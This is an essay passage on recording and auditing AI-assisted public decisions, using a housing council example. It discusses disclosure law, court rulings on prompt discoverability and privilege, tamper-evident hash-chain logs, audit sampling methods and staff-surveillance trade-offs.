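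Providers often object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. Under English freedom of information law, the council must weigh that objection against the public interest. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), a case about an automated credit check, the Court of Justice of the EU similarly held that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person can see. Much of what the father needs isn't secret, because he only has to compare the summary with his own file.

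Privacy is a harder limit because it protects people other than the company. The log of what the officer opened is her personal data as well as evidence in his case, and the file names a health visitor and describes a child's illness. Restricting who can read the record is usually better than not keeping it. Susskind (2026) explains in *Discoverability of AI Data* that the court in the American copyright litigation against OpenAI ordered the company to produce millions of ChatGPT logs, and considered that anonymisation and a protective order would meet the privacy concerns.

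The same court refused OpenAI's request for the *New York Times*'s logs of its own AI use, finding them irrelevant to the central issue and their production disproportionate. The newspaper would have had to review more than 80,000 entries, which the court estimated would take over 1,300 hours and cost more than $1 million for the privilege review alone. A large, unsorted log can therefore be easier to withhold than a small one. If the council files each entry under a case number, the father can ask for his dozen entries and nobody has to read the rest.

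### Prompts and chats in court

In a recent American case, the court treated an AI's selection of documents as part of an expert's reasoning. The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, is suing Shell companies over a fuel terminal in Connecticut. Its expert, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes, worked with an assistant who used OpenAI's GPT-4o to filter documents. She testified that she had used AI "as a sieve". In May 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the group to disclose any prompts that Oreskes or her team had used in producing her report (quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Prompts Generated by an Expert Are Discoverable*, 2026). If a diligent search found no more prompts, the group had to say so in a signed response, and the court could impose sanctions if the response was untrue.

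In November 2026 a district judge upheld the order. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), he held that prompts used to decide which documents an expert reviews are part of the basis for her opinions, so they belong with her report. The same reasoning fits a judgment that AI has framed. But the ruling applies only to expert witnesses, and the Morgan rule still protects American officials from similar questions. The ruling also came too late to secure the full evidence. The group had told Shell that nobody stored the experimental prompts, and no complete record exists.

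Legal privilege can keep AI chats out of court, but judges disagree about when it does. Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence and later gave them to his lawyers. Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, held that prosecutors could read them because Claude isn't a lawyer, its privacy policy allowed Anthropic to pass data to third parties, and Heppner's lawyers hadn't asked him to use it. The last reason also put the chats outside the protection for work that lawyers prepare for a case. Rakoff suggested that the result might have been different if the lawyers had directed him to use Claude.

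*AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (Curl and Kshirsagar, 2026) calls the ruling flawed and asks whether a defendant who needs an AI translator would lose privilege too. Other judges have been more protective. Charlotin's *AI privilege* lists nine rulings up to May 2026. In three of them, American courts accepted that people without lawyers can protect the AI work they do on their own cases, though in one of the three, *Morgan v. V2X*, the litigant still had to name the tool. The list also includes a British tribunal's warning that putting client letters into an open tool such as ChatGPT waives privilege, while using a closed one avoids that risk.

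These disputes are about people preparing for litigation. An officer who asks a chatbot whether damp justifies priority is doing ordinary casework, so privilege would rarely cover the chat. If the father threatens to sue and the council's lawyers then investigate the tool, privilege is more likely to cover that investigation, as it covered Workday's bias tests. A council that wants its testing open to scrutiny should test routinely, before any dispute, and outside the legal department.

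### How a record can mislead

Even a record that the council keeps and discloses may be wrong. Missing entries are the most common problem and often the hardest to interpret. If 5% of cases lack an officer's first view, the software may have crashed at random, or officers may have skipped the field when they were busiest. An auditor can compare the incomplete cases with the rest. If quick approvals or complaints are far more common among the incomplete cases, officers probably reviewed many of them poorly.

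An applicant usually has twelve months to complain to the English local government ombudsman. A council that kept its logs for only six months, the minimum under the EU AI Act, would delete them before that deadline. It would be safer to keep the logs as long as the record of the decision, as California requires for the first drafts of AI-written police reports.

Later edits are more dangerous because the record still looks complete. An officer who learns of a complaint could add "considered health visitor's letter" to her notes, and a technician could change a score. Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts on Horizon remotely, which the Post Office denied for years while it relied on those accounts in court.

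An updated model can mislead an auditor even if nobody has tampered with the records. If the provider updated the tool in June, rerunning a March case may produce a summary that mentions the damp, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that the officer saw the same summary. AuntMinnie's *CAD marks to save or not to save* raised this problem with mammograms: different versions of the software could give different results, and most systems needed the raw image, which some practices didn't keep. The council therefore needs to store the version, the exact input and the output. Even the same version may give different answers on different runs, so an auditor should repeat each test several times.

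Reasons written after the fact deserve less weight than notes made at the time, and English courts already take this view. In *Ermakov* (1996), the Court of Appeal refused to let Westminster council defend a homelessness decision with reasons that contradicted its letter. That rule would stop the housing council from inventing a better reason for refusing the father. But it would also hold the council to the reasons in its letter, even though the tool drafted them and they may not have been the officer's.

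Turner suggests instructing an AI assistant to state its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. If the housing tool did this as it worked, the officer would learn, in time to act on it, that the tool had left out page 47. But a model's account of its own reasoning is incomplete evidence, because it can leave out what influenced the output and include plausible reasons that had no influence.

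### A small hash chain

Software can make later edits easy to detect. An append-only log accepts new entries at the end but doesn't let anyone change or remove old ones, so a correction appears as a new entry beside the original. A hash chain lets an outsider check that nobody has broken this rule. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data, and each fingerprint in the chain depends on the new entry and on the fingerprint before it:

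$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the new entry, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous fingerprint and $H$ is the rule that combines them. A toy rule shows how this works. Multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the new entry and keep the last two digits, starting from zero. Suppose the officer signed after eight seconds, and somebody later changes the 8 to 480:

| Entry | Original value | Fingerprint | Value after the edit | Fingerprint |
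|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 46 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| Seconds before signing | 8 | 30 | 480 | 02 |
| Pages opened | 1 | 11 | 1 | 15 |

The last entry is the same in both versions, but its fingerprint has changed from 11 to 15. An auditor who wrote down 11 at the time will know that somebody altered an earlier entry.

The toy rule is easy to cheat, because changing the 8 to 108 would leave every fingerprint unchanged. Real systems use rules such as SHA-256, which has $2^{256}$ possible fingerprints, and nobody has published a practical way to find two entries that share one.

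Someone who controls the whole log can still edit an entry and recalculate every fingerprint after it. They could also delete the last few entries, leaving a shorter chain that still looks valid. The council should send the latest fingerprint and the number of entries every day to someone it doesn't control, such as its external auditor. Changes to a day's entries will still be undetectable if they are made before that day's copy is sent.

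A hash chain can't show that an entry was true. If the officer typed "read full file" without opening it, the chain will preserve the false statement. It also can't reveal a chatbot conversation that nobody logged, or show that it was the officer using her account.

Permanent logs also conflict with the duty to delete personal data that is no longer needed. The council can keep the father's documents in ordinary storage and put only their fingerprints in the chain. It can then delete a document, and the chain will still show that the document existed. For short entries such as scores, the council should add a random number before calculating the fingerprint. Otherwise, anyone could discover a score by trying every value from 0 to 100.

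### Auditing the records

Auditors can check the records themselves, separately from the decisions, as follows:

1. Draw the sample from a list that the casework system didn't produce, such as the letters the council posted. Otherwise, cases with no record at all can't appear in it. Most of the sample should be random, with some extra cases that have missing fields, very fast approvals or complaints.
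2. Compare each record with logs that other systems keep. If the record shows the officer reading the full file from 10:02 to 10:20, the document server should show her opening it. The fingerprints should also match the copies held outside the council.
3. Compare the totals. If the provider billed for 10,600 summaries and the council has records of 10,000, the other 600 may be tests, or officers may have regenerated summaries until they got one they liked.
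4. Interview reviewers about particular cases before showing them the record. Ask what they do on the busiest days and what the form has no room for.
5. Look for work outside the logged tools. Network logs can show visits to chatbot sites, and a long paragraph that arrives in a letter in a single paste must have come from somewhere.

If 60 randomly chosen cases all match the independent logs, then by the rule of three, probably fewer than 5% of all cases are mismatched. This check would miss chatbot use on an officer's phone, which leaves no trace on the council's network.

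The auditor can estimate that kind of use with a survey that exposes nobody. Each officer privately flips a coin. On heads she answers "yes" regardless, and on tails she answers truthfully whether she has used an unlogged AI tool on a case. Nobody can tell whether a particular officer's "yes" was an admission, so she has less reason to lie. If a share $p$ of officers have used such a tool, the expected share of "yes" answers is $y = 0.5 + 0.5p$, so $p = 2y - 1$. For example, if 65 of 100 officers answer "yes", about 30% have used one, though the coin adds so much noise that the 95% interval runs from about 11% to 49%. The result could show the council roughly how much of the AI's influence is missing from its official record.

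### Surveillance and formality

A record detailed enough to expose an eight-second approval can also be used to monitor staff all day. A manager could use the time log to push slower officers to work faster, which would produce more of the empty approvals it is meant to help prevent. Officers who know that managers check their times may leave a file open while they do something else, which would make the log less useful as evidence. Ye warns that detailed process records can enable surveillance and simplistic judgments about effort.

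Records of disagreement are especially easy to misuse. In AuntMinnieEurope's 2026 conference report *ECR*, one speaker suggests that if a single radiologist keeps disagreeing with the AI, "maybe you have a problem with that radiologist". But she might also be the only one who notices the AI's mistakes, so the organisation should run a blind audit of her cases before drawing any conclusion.

Extra documentation can also make people resent the task. Parikh and Lexa (2026), in *Radiologist burnout*, report that some hospitals keep permanent records of AI findings and that some radiologists now add a note explaining why they disagree. The notes slow down only the radiologists who disagree, and Parikh and Lexa suggest that such low-value work contributes to resentment and burnout.

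An officer who has to write a first view forty times a day may paste in the same sentence each time or ask a chatbot for one. The record can then be as uninformative as the signature it was meant to explain. An auditor can often spot the pasted sentence by counting repeated wording, but a chatbot can easily vary the words.

Asking for first views in only a random sample of cases would ease that burden. To limit surveillance, the council can let auditors see individual logs while managers see only team totals, unless there is a specific complaint. This would make supervision less effective, since a manager couldn't quickly find an officer who approves everything. Auditors would have to look for that officer instead, and tell the manager only after checking her cases.
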